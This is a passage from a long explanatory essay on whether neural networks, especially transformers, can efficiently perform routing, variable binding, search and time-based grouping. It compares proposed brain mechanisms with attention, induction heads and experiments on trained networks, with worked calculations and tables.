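Marcus and colleagues call the list a preliminary guess. They describe four candidate mechanisms for routing and four for variable binding, and the candidates differ greatly. In one account of variable binding, each variable has its own region of the brain, and a network linking the regions ensures that "black" is the same symbol in "black cat" and "black sedan". In another, a network multiplies a list of numbers for the role by a list for the thing, much as Smolensky did, so that the same connections can bind "subject" to "dog" or to "cat". To avoid Smolensky's growing grids, it adds up each grid along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. Two lists of 100 numbers then give another list of 100 instead of a grid of 10,000, but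 the network can recover the original lists only approximately. Nobody knew whether the brain had the precise connections this would require.

The catalogue lists operations that artificial networks might perform inefficiently, but it doesn't show that they perform any of them inefficiently. Several are forms of pattern recognition, which such networks do well. Lacking a built-in instruction for an operation also doesn't necessarily make a system slow at it. A processor that can't multiply could calculate 40,000 × 50,000 by repeatedly adding 40,000, but if it shifted binary digits before adding, it would need at most 16 additions.

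In *Routing Thoughts*, Poggio (1984) considered routing, one of the operations on the list. He concluded that in a parallel computer with thousands of processors, routing takes about as much hardware as the processors' own computing, and perhaps more sophistication. If brains are similar, routing is a large part of what they do, but doubling the hardware is far less than an exponential increase.

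### Is the cortex uniform?

The best-known evidence for a uniform cortex comes from Mriganka Sur and his collaborators, who redirected visual input in ferrets to the primary auditory cortex, which then processed visual stimuli. Marcus and colleagues reply that the primary visual and auditory cortices are both sensory areas and may well share a design for recognising patterns. The rewired cortex also kept some of its original properties, and the resulting vision was defective. Marcus and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to redirect visual input to a less similar area, such as the prefrontal cortex.

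They also list anatomical differences between areas. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have up to 23 times as many spines (small protrusions that receive signals) in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual areas. Neurons in the frontal cortex are more likely to connect back to one another. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger, which may help activity there continue after a stimulus has gone.

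This is good evidence that areas differ, but weaker evidence that they perform different kinds of computation. A neuron with more spines could just be adding up more inputs in the same way. Layers of an artificial network with the same design can also do very different things because their weights differ. Marcus and colleagues say only that the evidence makes different computations plausible.

Critics of standard networks disagree about the brain. Marcus thinks these networks lack many specialized methods, while George and colleagues think they lack a single general one. George and colleagues describe the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, as largely uniform, and take this as a reason to expect a common set of principles behind general intelligence.

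Marcus and colleagues also wrote that deep learning had made few inroads into reasoning and language. That was fair in 2014, but transformers have since made great progress in both with a fairly uniform design. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, repeats one type of block 96 times. This is evidence against the need for a wide range of special circuits. But the block does more than compute weighted sums. Its attention mechanism routes information and divides competing scores by their total, which is close to gain control. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues called the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads and writes a separate memory, a step in the right direction. They thought it didn't go far enough because it still relied on a single training method to produce everything.

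### A million-fold slowdown?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quantified the efficiency objection in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), where he asked whether larger versions of GPT-3 could become AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities). His first example was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's program AlphaZero uses to look ahead in chess and Go.

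AlphaZero builds a tree of possible future positions. In each round, it follows the most promising moves to a position it hasn't examined yet and uses a neural network to evaluate that position. It then updates its estimates for all the moves that led there. After several hundred rounds, it plays the move it has explored most. The network learned to evaluate positions through training, but DeepMind's engineers wrote the search procedure.

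Byrnes accepted that a recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, could in principle learn to do the search too. But it would have to use a graphics chip's parallel arithmetic to imitate a serial computer, and then run the search on that imitation, when engineers would have run it in parallel. He guessed that this might be a million times slower than a well-written program. At that speed, a one-second search would take eleven and a half days. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take 40 years to make up the difference.

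Byrnes's claim is about a constant factor. He stated it with low confidence and gave no calculation. He also assumed that the network would have to copy the program's method, and his critics attacked that assumption.

### Can a network do without search?

The pseudonymous writer gwern replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay that networks can absorb tree search with a reasonable amount of computation. One design, TreeQN, builds and evaluates a tree of future states inside the network. More importantly, a good enough network may not need a tree, because training can teach it to recognise the moves a search would have found. gwern was willing to bet that a larger network without search could match MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, if it had 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

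He cited Andy Jones, who reported in 2021 that, in the board game Hex, ten times as much computing during training could replace about 15 times as much during play. Another participant doubted that this applied to MuZero and pointed out that DeepMind hadn't published MuZero's results at chess or Go without search. DeepMind had published such results for an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which scored 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without. That difference corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

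Both sides cited *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, a 2020 paper by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues that varied how MuZero planned in a range of games and control tasks. Looking just two steps ahead was enough for surprisingly strong play, even in Go on a small 9 by 9 board. Planning was most useful during training, when it provided better examples for the network to learn from. But gwern's opponent read the results as showing that the 9 by 9 Go player, without any search, was weaker than a program of strong amateur standard.

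These findings are compatible, because a little search can help a lot even if more search may add little. The test without search doesn't settle gwern's bet either, because it removed search without making the network larger.

A later result in chess comes closer to testing this view. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose moves without explicit search. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, although its rating against other programs was only about 2,300. A network of this size could not have played at grandmaster level if doing so required it to imitate a search program step by step at a million-fold slowdown.

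However, the training data contained about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. The positions came from 10 million games, and a person would have to play more than 340 games a day for 80 years to play that many. The network could play without searching because it had learned from searches Stockfish had already done. For chess, the result therefore removes most of the worry about a constant factor, but not the worry about training data.

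### Multiplying one activation by another

Byrnes looked at TreeQN's code and found that its designers had written some operations specifically for trees. He conceded that if the term "neural network" covers any operation that would look normal in deep learning code, these networks can run a much wider range of programs efficiently than he had assumed. But some of those programs would have little in common with a stack of pattern detectors.

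Jacob Cannell, another participant, pointed out that transformers use attention to multiply activations (numbers computed from the current input) by each other, as when comparing a query with a key, whereas plain feedforward networks multiply activations only by stored weights. He argued that this greatly expands what a network can compute efficiently. He saw few other essential components in brain circuits, and mentioned multiplicative gating, where one signal controls the strength of another, and efficient ways to keep most units inactive.

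A short calculation shows how much it costs to do without this kind of multiplication. For x and y between 0 and 1,

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

Sixteen ReLU units can approximate each square by a line with 16 straight pieces. The approximation is at most 1/1,024 too high and never too low, so 32 units give the product to within about 0.001. Doubling the number of units would cut the error to a quarter. So at any given precision, a plain network needs more units by a constant factor.

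Ordinary training may need more data, as with the million copies of the "above" rule, because it would have to discover the 32 units separately in each place that needs a product. A transformer has multiplication built into its design. Constantin classed new designs such as the Neural Turing Machine as minor advances, and the transformer would probably count as another, though such an advance can still make a large practical difference.

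### Analysis by synthesis

Byrnes used the tree search example only as background to his main argument. He thinks the neocortex uses analysis by synthesis, meaning it explains an input by searching for the model that would generate it.

One program for reading handwritten digits has ten generative models, each of which can produce pictures of one digit. Given a new picture, the program measures how well each model can account for it and chooses the digit whose model does best. An ordinary classifier instead goes straight from the pixels to a label. Byrnes found it suggestive that the ten-model program reportedly makes mistakes that resemble people's.

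Byrnes proposes that the neocortex combines small models, because nobody could store a separate one for every possible scene. The models for "purple" and "jar" go together because their predictions are compatible, but those for "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other. Someone who hears about a "banana blanket" tries combinations until one fits, and probably settles on a blanket with pictures of bananas. Planning works similarly. To fit a book into a full bag, a person imagines different positions for the book and the other contents until everything fits, and then does what they imagined.

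Search can give better results with more time, as when someone stares at a picture and suddenly sees a camouflaged animal. It also lets a learner learn the easier direction of a problem. Multiplying 89 by 97 is simple, but few people can look at 8,633 and see its factors. Someone who can divide will find them by trying the prime numbers in order, succeeding on the 24th. Byrnes's own examples are mathematical proofs and inventions, where working out what a given step would do is much easier than knowing immediately which step to take first.

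But search can also take a lot of computation. Trial division, for example, may have to go ten times as far when a number has two more digits. A brain that relies on search therefore needs good guesses about where to look, and pattern recognition is a natural way to provide them. AlphaZero combines search and pattern recognition in this way.

One participant objected that children can tell cats from dogs long before they can draw either. Byrnes answered that the relevant skill is imagining a cat, not drawing one, but agreed that his case was less clear for images than for proofs. When another participant asked whether the generative models might themselves be deep neural networks, Byrnes thought they probably would be, as in the digit program. This narrows his case, because the weighted sums may be adequate as components, and the missing part would be a procedure that searches for the right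 combination of models.

George and colleagues built a vision system along these lines, the Recursive Cortical Network. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface, which should help it to recognise unusual objects, such as a rainbow-coloured banana. The same model can name an object, separate it from the background or reason about its hidden parts, whereas engineers often train a different network for each task. In 2017, the team reported that the system beat deep networks at reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data. This is direct evidence that the right assumptions can reduce the amount of training data needed, but the task is narrow and assumptions about outlines suit letters particularly well.

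Byrnes suspected that GPT-3 had learned to approximate analysis by synthesis, with each layer doing roughly one round of communication between models. He expected the approximation to work only within the range of the training data and to take far more examples to learn. He predicted that a future language model could learn to use a physics concept such as quantum capacitance from many texts, but not from one good explanation in its training data. A physics student might need only that explanation. He acknowledged that the student has already spent years acquiring other models to build on, so a fair comparison should include those years.

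He also accepted that a transformer can adapt quickly to an explanation in its prompt, which changes its activations but not its weights. He doubted that it could build one new idea on another in this way, partly because each forward pass has a limited number of layers.

### How Byrnes changed the claim

After the exchange with gwern, Byrnes corrected his essay. He had originally claimed that some kinds of information processing are extremely inefficient for anything made of "matrix multiplications, ReLUs, etc.", but he came to think that the "etc." made this too vague. His corrected claim is that for any *specific* architecture or learning algorithm, some kinds of processing are extremely inefficient.

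The new claim is easier to defend but weaker as an objection, because it should apply to brains as well. One participant observed that multiplying even tiny matrices in one's head is much harder than recognising a dog. Byrnes replied that people have no direct access to their own neurons, and that GPT-3 would also do badly if asked to simulate one of its own layers. That seems right, and it means that a chatbot's mistakes in arithmetic don't show that arithmetic requires a lot of computation in neural networks, any more than a person's mistakes show that it does in neurons.

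In 2023, Byrnes added a warning to the essay that readers should not assume he still agreed with most of it. His later writing keeps the contrast between brains and language models but puts more emphasis on learning. In 2025, he argued that the cortex has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. In 2026, he argued that training a network to imitate people cannot give it their ability to keep learning and make lasting changes to what they know.

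Byrnes's critics reply that the cortex may already be doing something close to deep learning in a form that researchers don't recognise. They add that several architectures quite unlike the transformer now perform about as well as it does, which suggests that scale matters more than design. But the similar results could also mean that all these architectures share a limitation. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need a system that learns as Byrnes describes and can match language models on the same tasks with much less data.

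## Routing: sending information where the input says it should go

In the problem "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the first four words pair two people with two attributes, and the last word names the person whose attribute is the answer, "tall". Li and Webb (2026) train neural networks on problems of this form, with arbitrary words, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* The name "Bob" alone doesn't determine the answer, because Bob may be friendly in the next problem. The rule stays the same, but the correct word and its position change from problem to problem.

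Rules of inference work the same way. To use "if P then Q", a reasoner has to find a rule whose condition matches a known fact and carry its conclusion to the next step, whatever P and Q are about. Pattern detection can find the match, but something still has to move the conclusion. Routing was on the 2014 list of brain operations by Marcus and colleagues. Because a plain feedforward network has fixed connections, routing is an obvious candidate for something these networks do badly.

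### Routing in the visual system

The image of a letter can fall anywhere on the retina and be any size, so the brain would need a huge number of templates to store one for every case. In *A Neurobiological Model of Visual Attention and Invariant Pattern Recognition* (1993), Olshausen, Anderson and Van Essen proposed that the brain instead moves the image to a standard position and compares it with a few stored templates.

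Their smallest example has 33 input cells in the bottom row, 5 output cells in the top row and two rows in between. Each cell above the bottom row receives connections from five cells in the row below. Those five cells are spaced one apart at the first stage, two apart at the second and four apart at the third. This makes the middle rows 29 and 21 cells long, and the output can show any five neighbouring inputs. For example, to show inputs 12 to 16, the circuit could shift the image by 3 places at the first stage, 0 at the second and 8 at the third. Separate control cells make the shifts by multiplying the strengths of the connections.

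Olshausen and colleagues assigned each control cell to a small group of neighbouring connections. One cell per connection would require an enormous number of cells, and one per position and size would require each cell to reach too many connections. The full model blurs the scene into blobs, picks the brightest or largest blob and sends the details inside it to a memory for recognition. It then suppresses that part of the scene and moves on to the next blob. The model can recognise only one object at a time, which fits psychological evidence that people do the same.

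This account is a model, and its suggestion that the control signals come from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain, is a hypothesis. Researchers have, however, measured how attention affects single cells. When an animal sees two objects that both drive a cell, the cell fires at roughly the average of the rates each object would cause alone. If the animal attends to one of them, the cell fires almost as if the other weren't there, as Harnack, Ernst and Pawelzik (2013) note in *A model for selective visual attention predicts information routing*.

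Routing would explain this, and later models reproduce more of the data. The model in *A Unifying Mechanistic Model of Selective Attention in Spiking Neurons* accounts for five measured effects of attention. After the network in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* was trained to recognise and separate objects, attention multiplied the responses of some of its units, as it does in primates. These models show that routing can produce the effects, but other mechanisms, such as competition between cells that inhibit one another, might produce them too.

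### Gates in working memory

Reasoning also requires routing information a person is holding in mind. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes an influential model in which the prefrontal cortex holds the contents of working memory, and loops through the basal ganglia open a gate to let new information in and close it to protect what is already there.

*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes how such gates could form a switchboard. The brain might have separate buffers, groups of cells that each hold one variable, such as the subject or object of a sentence. To connect two buffers, the basal ganglia would stop inhibiting a relay in the thalamus. ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, works in a similar way. About every 50 milliseconds, it checks the conditions of tens of thousands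 of rules in parallel, and the rule that applies moves information from one buffer to another.

Copying between buffers is hard because the pattern for "chair" in one buffer may have nothing in common with the pattern for "chair" in another. If a network links the buffers, as in the account of "black cat" and "black sedan", the brain could copy "chair" by switching on the connections between two buffers. It could switch them off when the buffers should hold different things. Marblestone and colleagues stress that they match functions to brain areas only tentatively.

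The evidence for these gates is mixed. *Convergence of inputs from the basal ganglia* reports that in mice, fibres from the basal ganglia end on relay cells in the thalamus that also receive signals from the motor cortex. It also traces a path from one motor area through the thalamus to another. So the wiring for a gate exists there, but the experiments didn't test whether it controls what passes between cortical areas.

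*A rapid theta network mechanism for flexible information encoding* cites brain imaging, drug studies and neuropsychology as evidence for a gate in the human striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia. But *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* found no increase in striatal activity when the gate should have opened, although its task didn't fully capture the mechanism in the models. According to the review *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions*, the evidence doesn't clearly favour gating over the rival idea that loops through the basal ganglia help to maintain memories.

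### The cost in a plain network

Suppose that a value x lies between 0 and 1, and that a gate g is 1 when a path is open and 0 when it is closed. One ordinary unit can then act as the gate:

ReLU(x + g − 1)

If g is 1, the unit outputs x. If g is 0, the total is x − 1, which is never positive, so the unit outputs 0.

To choose among N sources, a network can use N such units, open one gate and add up the outputs. If each source is a list of D numbers, the network needs N × D units. With ten words and 64 numbers per word, 640 units can deliver the chosen word to one place. The network needs more units to set the gates. If the input names a position, one detector per position is enough, but if it names a person, the network has to compare that name with every word.

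The number of gated units needed depends on the number of places and the length of the lists, but not on how many different words there are. The "above" rule needed 970,200 AND units for 100 objects because every object had its own units. If each object is represented by a list of numbers instead, the same 640 gated units can move any of them.

If every position must be able to fetch from every other, the simple design needs N² × D units, or 64 million for 1,000 positions. Networks of two-way switches, which the mathematician Václav Beneš studied in the 1960s, need fewer units and can send N inputs to N outputs in any order. For 1,024 positions, such a network has 19 stages of 512 switches. At four gated units per switch, that is about 39,000 units for each number in the list, compared with about a million in the simple design. But the network sends each input to only one output, and it also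 needs a way to work out the switch settings.

The number of units is therefore manageable. A bigger problem is that each gated unit has its own weights, so training may have to include examples of every path, as with the copies of the "above" rule.

The gated unit also works only if the gate is fully open or fully closed. With x = 0.8 and g = 0.5, it outputs 0.3 instead of the correct product, 0.4. A plain network can only approximate the product of two real numbers, and the 32-unit design described earlier needs about three times as many units for each further decimal digit. Dmitry Yarotsky showed in 2017 that in deeper networks the number of units need only grow in proportion to the number of digits.

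No finite ReLU network can compute the product of two inputs x and y exactly, because the network's graph is made of flat pieces and the graph of xy is curved. Siddhant Jayakumar and colleagues at DeepMind used this fact in 2020 to argue that layers that multiply two inputs enlarge the set of functions a network can compute. They treated gating, attention and networks that generate the weights of other networks as versions of this multiplication. Few tasks need exact products, so the practical case for these layers depends more on the team's experiments, in which they improved language models and game-playing agents.

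### How attention routes information

Attention multiplies activations directly. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the calculation. Each position i starts with a list of numbers xᵢ, and one attention "head" then does the following:

1. It multiplies xᵢ by three matrices of learned weights to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
2. For every pair of positions, it computes a score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the queries and keys.
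3. It turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to 1. The weight αᵢⱼ is exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all positions k. This step is called softmax.
4. It adds up the values in these proportions, αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + …, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to xᵢ.

In the example about Alice and Bob, suppose an earlier layer has copied each name to the position of the attribute that follows it. Then the key at "friendly" stands for Alice, the key at "tall" stands for Bob, and the query at the final "Bob" is (0, 3).

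| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0, 0 |
| friendly | 3, 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 1, 0 |
| Bob | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0, 0 |
| tall | 0, 3 | 6.36 | 0.993 | 0, 1 |
| Bob (asking) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0, 0 |

The head's result is (0.002, 0.993), which is almost exactly the value for "tall". If the last word were "Alice", the query would be (3, 0), and the same matrices would retrieve the value for "friendly".

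The matrices are also the same for every position, so their size doesn't depend on the length of the text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, each position has 768 numbers, and each head uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. One head therefore has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights:

| Positions | Gated units in the simple plain network | Weights in one attention head | Scores to compute |
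|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,400 | 196,608 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 64 million | 196,608 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 640 billion | 196,608 | 10 billion |

Attention has less to store and learn than the simple plain network, because it uses the same matrices for every pair of positions. Training on one pair therefore improves the matrices that handle all the others. Attention doesn't save much arithmetic, because it also has to handle 64 numbers for every pair. Sharing also avoids the problem with "chair", because a word has the same basic code wherever it occurs.

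However, longer texts require larger gaps between scores. If the example had 999 other positions, each with a score of 0, "tall" would get only 37% of the weight. Its score would have to rise from 6.4 to about 12 to restore the original 99%.

### What attention does cheaply, and what it doesn't

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved bounds on how large various networks must be to perform a routing task called sparse averaging. Each of N positions contains a list of d′ numbers and the indices of q positions. The correct output at each position is the average of the lists at those q positions. If q is 1, the task is to copy the list at the indexed position.

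| Network | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Length of queries, keys and values | Roughly d′ + q log N is enough |
| Feedforward | Units in the first hidden layer | At least N × d′/2 |
| Recurrent | Bits of memory | At least (N − 1)/2 |

If a feedforward network has too few units in its first layer, some change to the data alters the correct answer but leaves all of that layer's weighted sums the same, so later layers can't detect it. A recurrent network reads one position at a time, so if all the data comes before the requests, it has to store everything that might be requested later.

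The theorem shows that a feedforward network must get bigger as the input gets longer, while an attention layer hardly has to grow. It doesn't show that the feedforward network has to do more arithmetic. N × d′/2 units is only half the number of data numbers in the input. The comparison also leaves out the key and value that a transformer stores for each of the N positions, because it measures the length of the lists at a single position.

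Sanford and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 20 positions, lists of four numbers, q = 3 and 1,000 training examples. Only the attention layer did well on new examples. The feedforward network had 256 hidden units, well above the theorem's minimum of 40, so the theorem doesn't explain its failure. It may have needed more units than that minimum, or more examples.

Attention is also good at finding pairs. In one task, each position holds a whole number, and the output there must show whether adding some number in the input gives a multiple of M. With M = 10, 3 and 7 match. A single head can do this by placing each number on a circle, as on a clock face. The query for x is (cos(2πx/M), sin(2πx/M)), and the key for y is (cos(2πy/M), −sin(2πy/M)). Their dot product is cos(2π(x + y)/M), which is 1 for 3 and 7 but only 0.81 for 3 and 6. Scaling up the scores concentrates the softmax weight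 on the match, and an extra blank position receives most of the weight when nothing matches.

Triples are much harder. If three numbers have to add up to a multiple of M, the number of heads in a single attention layer, multiplied by the length of its lists and by its precision, has to grow almost in proportion to N. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that deeper transformers can't solve the problem efficiently either. A modified form of attention that scores triples can solve it, but it computes N³ scores, or a billion for 1,000 positions.

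This limit probably matters little for everyday reasoning. Two layers are enough if two of the three numbers are always neighbours, and Sanford and colleagues expect language to contain similar clues about which words belong together. Even a rule with three variables may only require matching pairs. A network that stores each fact at one position can infer "the vase is above the floor" from "the vase is above the table" and "the table is above the floor" just by matching the end of one fact with the start of the other.

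### Routes inside trained transformers

Real transformers learn to route in this way. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Ana Ruiz" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Ana", one head has already copied "Ana" to the position of "Ruiz" as a label. A later head, called the "induction head", matches the current "Ana" to that label and raises the probability of "Ruiz" as the next word. This works even for names that were not in the training data. Such heads appear suddenly during training, around the time models get much better at using their context. Experiments on small models support a causal link, but the evidence for large ones is mostly correlational.

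Models seem to use temporary labels to connect people or objects with their attributes. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2024 that a language model adds the same abstract label to an entity and its attribute, and later uses the label of one to find the other. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding that the labels encode order. If box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, a model looks up the second fruit to find the colour of the fruit in box B.

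*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found, however, that order becomes an unreliable label in the middle of a long list, and that models also use the content of the paired word and a direct pointer to the answer. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the word in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 6% when they also blocked attention to the word after it. The model was therefore using these routes, but it was combining several imperfect signals, whereas a computer program would follow one exact pointer.

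*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports a mapping from a model's activations on program code to a small space in which all the uses of a variable form a tight cluster, whatever code surrounds them. But the mapping starts with a classifier that has learned to tell the variables apart, so we should expect some clustering. The clusters show that the activations contain each variable's identity, but not that the model uses it to route values.

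### Does routing require attention?

Li and Webb tested this directly. As well as the task about people and attributes, they used sequences such as "dog cat dog, sun hat", where the next word is "sun" because the first and third words match. After "dog cat cat, sun hat", it is "hat". They trained networks from scratch and then altered the activity at the third word, replacing the average pattern for one rule with that for the other. If the network represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should flip. For a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, the results depended heavily on the training data:

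| Training data | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| 50 different words, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 words or more, 2 rules | Close to 100% |

The transformer trained on 100 words and two rules still gave correct answers, so it had found a shortcut. Much longer training replaced the shortcut with something closer to a rule. Shortcuts can also cause errors. In another experiment with 100 words, each word had a fixed role during training, and the model failed when the test reversed the roles.

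Surprisingly, a plain feedforward network with no attention also learned the task, and its answers flipped 100% of the time in all five runs. It had 17 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 94 million, and took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, twice as many as the transformer. With 10,000 words there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible problems, and the network trained on 5 million of them, or one in four billion, so it can't have memorised the answers. A larger plain network also learned to match people with their attributes, and all its answers flipped.

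This is strong evidence against the view that a plain network needs a separate template for every combination of objects, but weaker evidence about longer inputs. Each input had only five words and two possible sources for the answer. For a task that small, the gated design needs only 128 units to move a list of 64 numbers, and each of the network's hidden layers had 2,048. Li and Webb don't know how the network solves the task, and they didn't test whether it could learn to route among hundreds of positions. Their result is compatible with the failure of the feedforward network in Sanford and colleagues' experiment, which used four times as many positions and one five-thousandth as many examples.

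### Is attention still affine plus nonlinearity?

Attention is not pattern matching in the strict sense, because its scores multiply activations by other activations, and the input determines how much of each value goes into the mixture. The other parts are simpler. The queries, keys and values are ordinary weighted sums, and softmax is a fairly simple nonlinear function.

Attention is still pattern matching in a broader sense. An ordinary unit takes the dot product of its input with a fixed template. Attention scores are also dot products, but the template is a query computed from the current input. A plain network can approximate these multiplications, so attention is consistent with the argument that simple units can make up a reasoner. However, it counts against the stronger claim that an efficient reasoner needs only fixed templates.

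The objection about routing still applies to some extent to plain networks, mainly because they have to learn each path separately. It applies much less to transformers, which learn one set of matrices for all paths. The remaining problem is the amount of computation needed to compare everything with everything. For a novel of 100,000 words, one head computes about 5 billion scores even if it compares each word only with earlier ones, and a large model has thousands of heads. A person who wonders which character owned the knife presumably doesn't compare every word in the book with every other, so the brain may have a more efficient way to find what it needs.

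## Time: grouping events and reading the timing of spikes

Someone who hears a crash and then a shout connects the two without comparing either with everything else in memory. Timing is a clue to what belongs together, and using it takes little computation. But "temporal clustering" can refer to two different claims. The first is that brains learn concepts by grouping things that repeatedly occur close together in time. The second is that neurons compute with the exact arrival times of spikes, the brief electrical pulses they send. A brain could learn from a slow sequence of pictures without millisecond precision, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

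### Pictures that follow one another

Yasushi Miyashita published the classic evidence for temporal grouping in 1988. He repeatedly showed monkeys 97 computer-generated fractal patterns in a fixed order. The order didn't matter for their task, which was to judge whether a second picture matched the first. After training, cells in the temporal cortex that responded to one pattern also tended to respond to patterns up to about five places away in the sequence, although neighbouring patterns looked nothing alike.

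Miyashita recorded the cells after training. In *Neuronal representations of stimulus associations develop in the temporal lobe during learning*, Messinger, Squire and colleagues recorded cells while monkeys were learning which pictures went together, and found that the cells' responses to paired pictures became more similar as the monkeys learned.

The same mechanism could help a brain to recognise one object in many views. When the eyes move, the image of a cup lands on a different part of the retina, but the cup is still there, so images that follow each other within a fraction of a second usually show the same thing. Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, broke this regularity. When a monkey moved its eyes towards an object at one position, they swapped the object for another during the movement, when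 the monkey could hardly see. If cells learn from closeness in time, a cell that prefers the first object should start to respond more similarly to both, but only at that position.

The cells did change in this way. The effect was significant in single neurons after one hour and grew with more experience. A follow-up, *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (Li and DiCarlo, 2010), found a similar effect for object size that did not depend on eye movements. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) then used a model of how single cells change to predict how such experience alters people's ability to recognise objects. The model got the direction, size and time course of the changes largely right.

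This is strong evidence that brains use closeness in time to learn what an object looks like. It is weaker evidence about how they learn concepts such as "mortal" or "north of". In Constantin's terms, a cell that recognises a cup anywhere on the retina has a good percept.

### Events without surprises

*Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure* (Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) studied something closer to a concept, which is how people divide experience into events. A common theory is that people notice a new event when something surprising happens. To test another explanation, Schapiro's team designed a sequence in which every item was equally surprising.

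The experiment used 15 abstract images in three "communities" of five. Each image could be followed by four others, all equally likely. In each community, the three inner images led only to members of the same community. The two boundary images led to the three inner ones and to one image in a neighbouring community. A random walk through the images stays in a community for ten steps on average, but the step that leaves is as likely as any other step from the same image.

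The images in a community have something else in common, which is what can come next:

| Pair of images | Possible successors in common (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Two inner images of one community | 3 |
| Two boundary images of one community | 3 |
| An inner and a boundary image of one community | 2 |
| Two linked images in different communities | 0 |

Participants watched 1,400 images and judged whether each was rotated, a task unrelated to the images' order. When later asked to mark natural breaks in a sequence, they tended to choose the moves between communities. Brain scans also showed that images from the same community produced more similar patterns of activity in parts of the frontal and temporal cortex.

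Scans taken close together in time look alike anyway, so the team compared pairs of images the same number of steps apart. *Schapiro 2013* (2013), a post on a brain-imaging methods blog, asks whether this was enough, because the pauses between images varied and two steps could take from 3 to 11 seconds. This problem doesn't affect the participants' choices of where to put the breaks.

Later work supports the effect but also shows its limits. *Process reveals structure* (Karuza, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of walking through such a network. People slowed down sharply at a new community if the walk had sampled each community thoroughly, so the order of experience matters as well as the network's structure. *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* measured electrical activity at the scalp in 32 people. The average correlation was 0.35 for images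 in the same community and 0.29 for images on either side of a learned boundary, a small difference (p = 0.02).

*Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings of single cells in 17 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. For each patient, the researchers chose six pictures that certain cells responded to and placed them on a pyramid-shaped graph. In six phases of the experiment, only directly linked pictures could follow each other. In the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which are important for memory, 97 cells gradually responded more to pictures linked to the one they had originally preferred. These cells made up 16% and 20% of those recorded in the two areas, more than expected by chance.

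The change persisted when the pictures returned to a random order and the patients had a different task. None of the patients reported noticing a graph-like pattern. The cells' activity also matched which pictures were likely to appear soon better than it matched the shortest route between two pictures, so their grouping included a kind of prediction.

### Two algorithms that group by time

*Slow Feature Analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) starts from the observation that raw sensory signals change quickly while their causes change slowly. When a zebra walks past, the brightness at one point on the retina flickers between black and white, but the zebra stays in view for several seconds. The paper's algorithm therefore looks for functions of the input whose output y changes as slowly as possible, as measured by the average of (dy/dt)².

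A constant output would be slowest of all, and useless. To exclude it, the algorithm requires y to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each further feature must also be uncorrelated with the ones already found. The steps are:

1. Expand the input with nonlinear terms. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ might become x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².
2. Rescale and combine these terms so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
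3. Calculate how fast each one changes, and find the weighted sum that changes least.

Wiskott and Sejnowski illustrate this with two inputs that both fluctuate quickly, x₁ = sin t + cos²(11t) and x₂ = cos(11t). The algorithm finds x₁ − x₂², which is just sin t:

| Signal, scaled to variance 1 | Average of (dy/dt)² |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 97.6 |
| x₂ | 121 |
| x₁ − x₂² | 1 |

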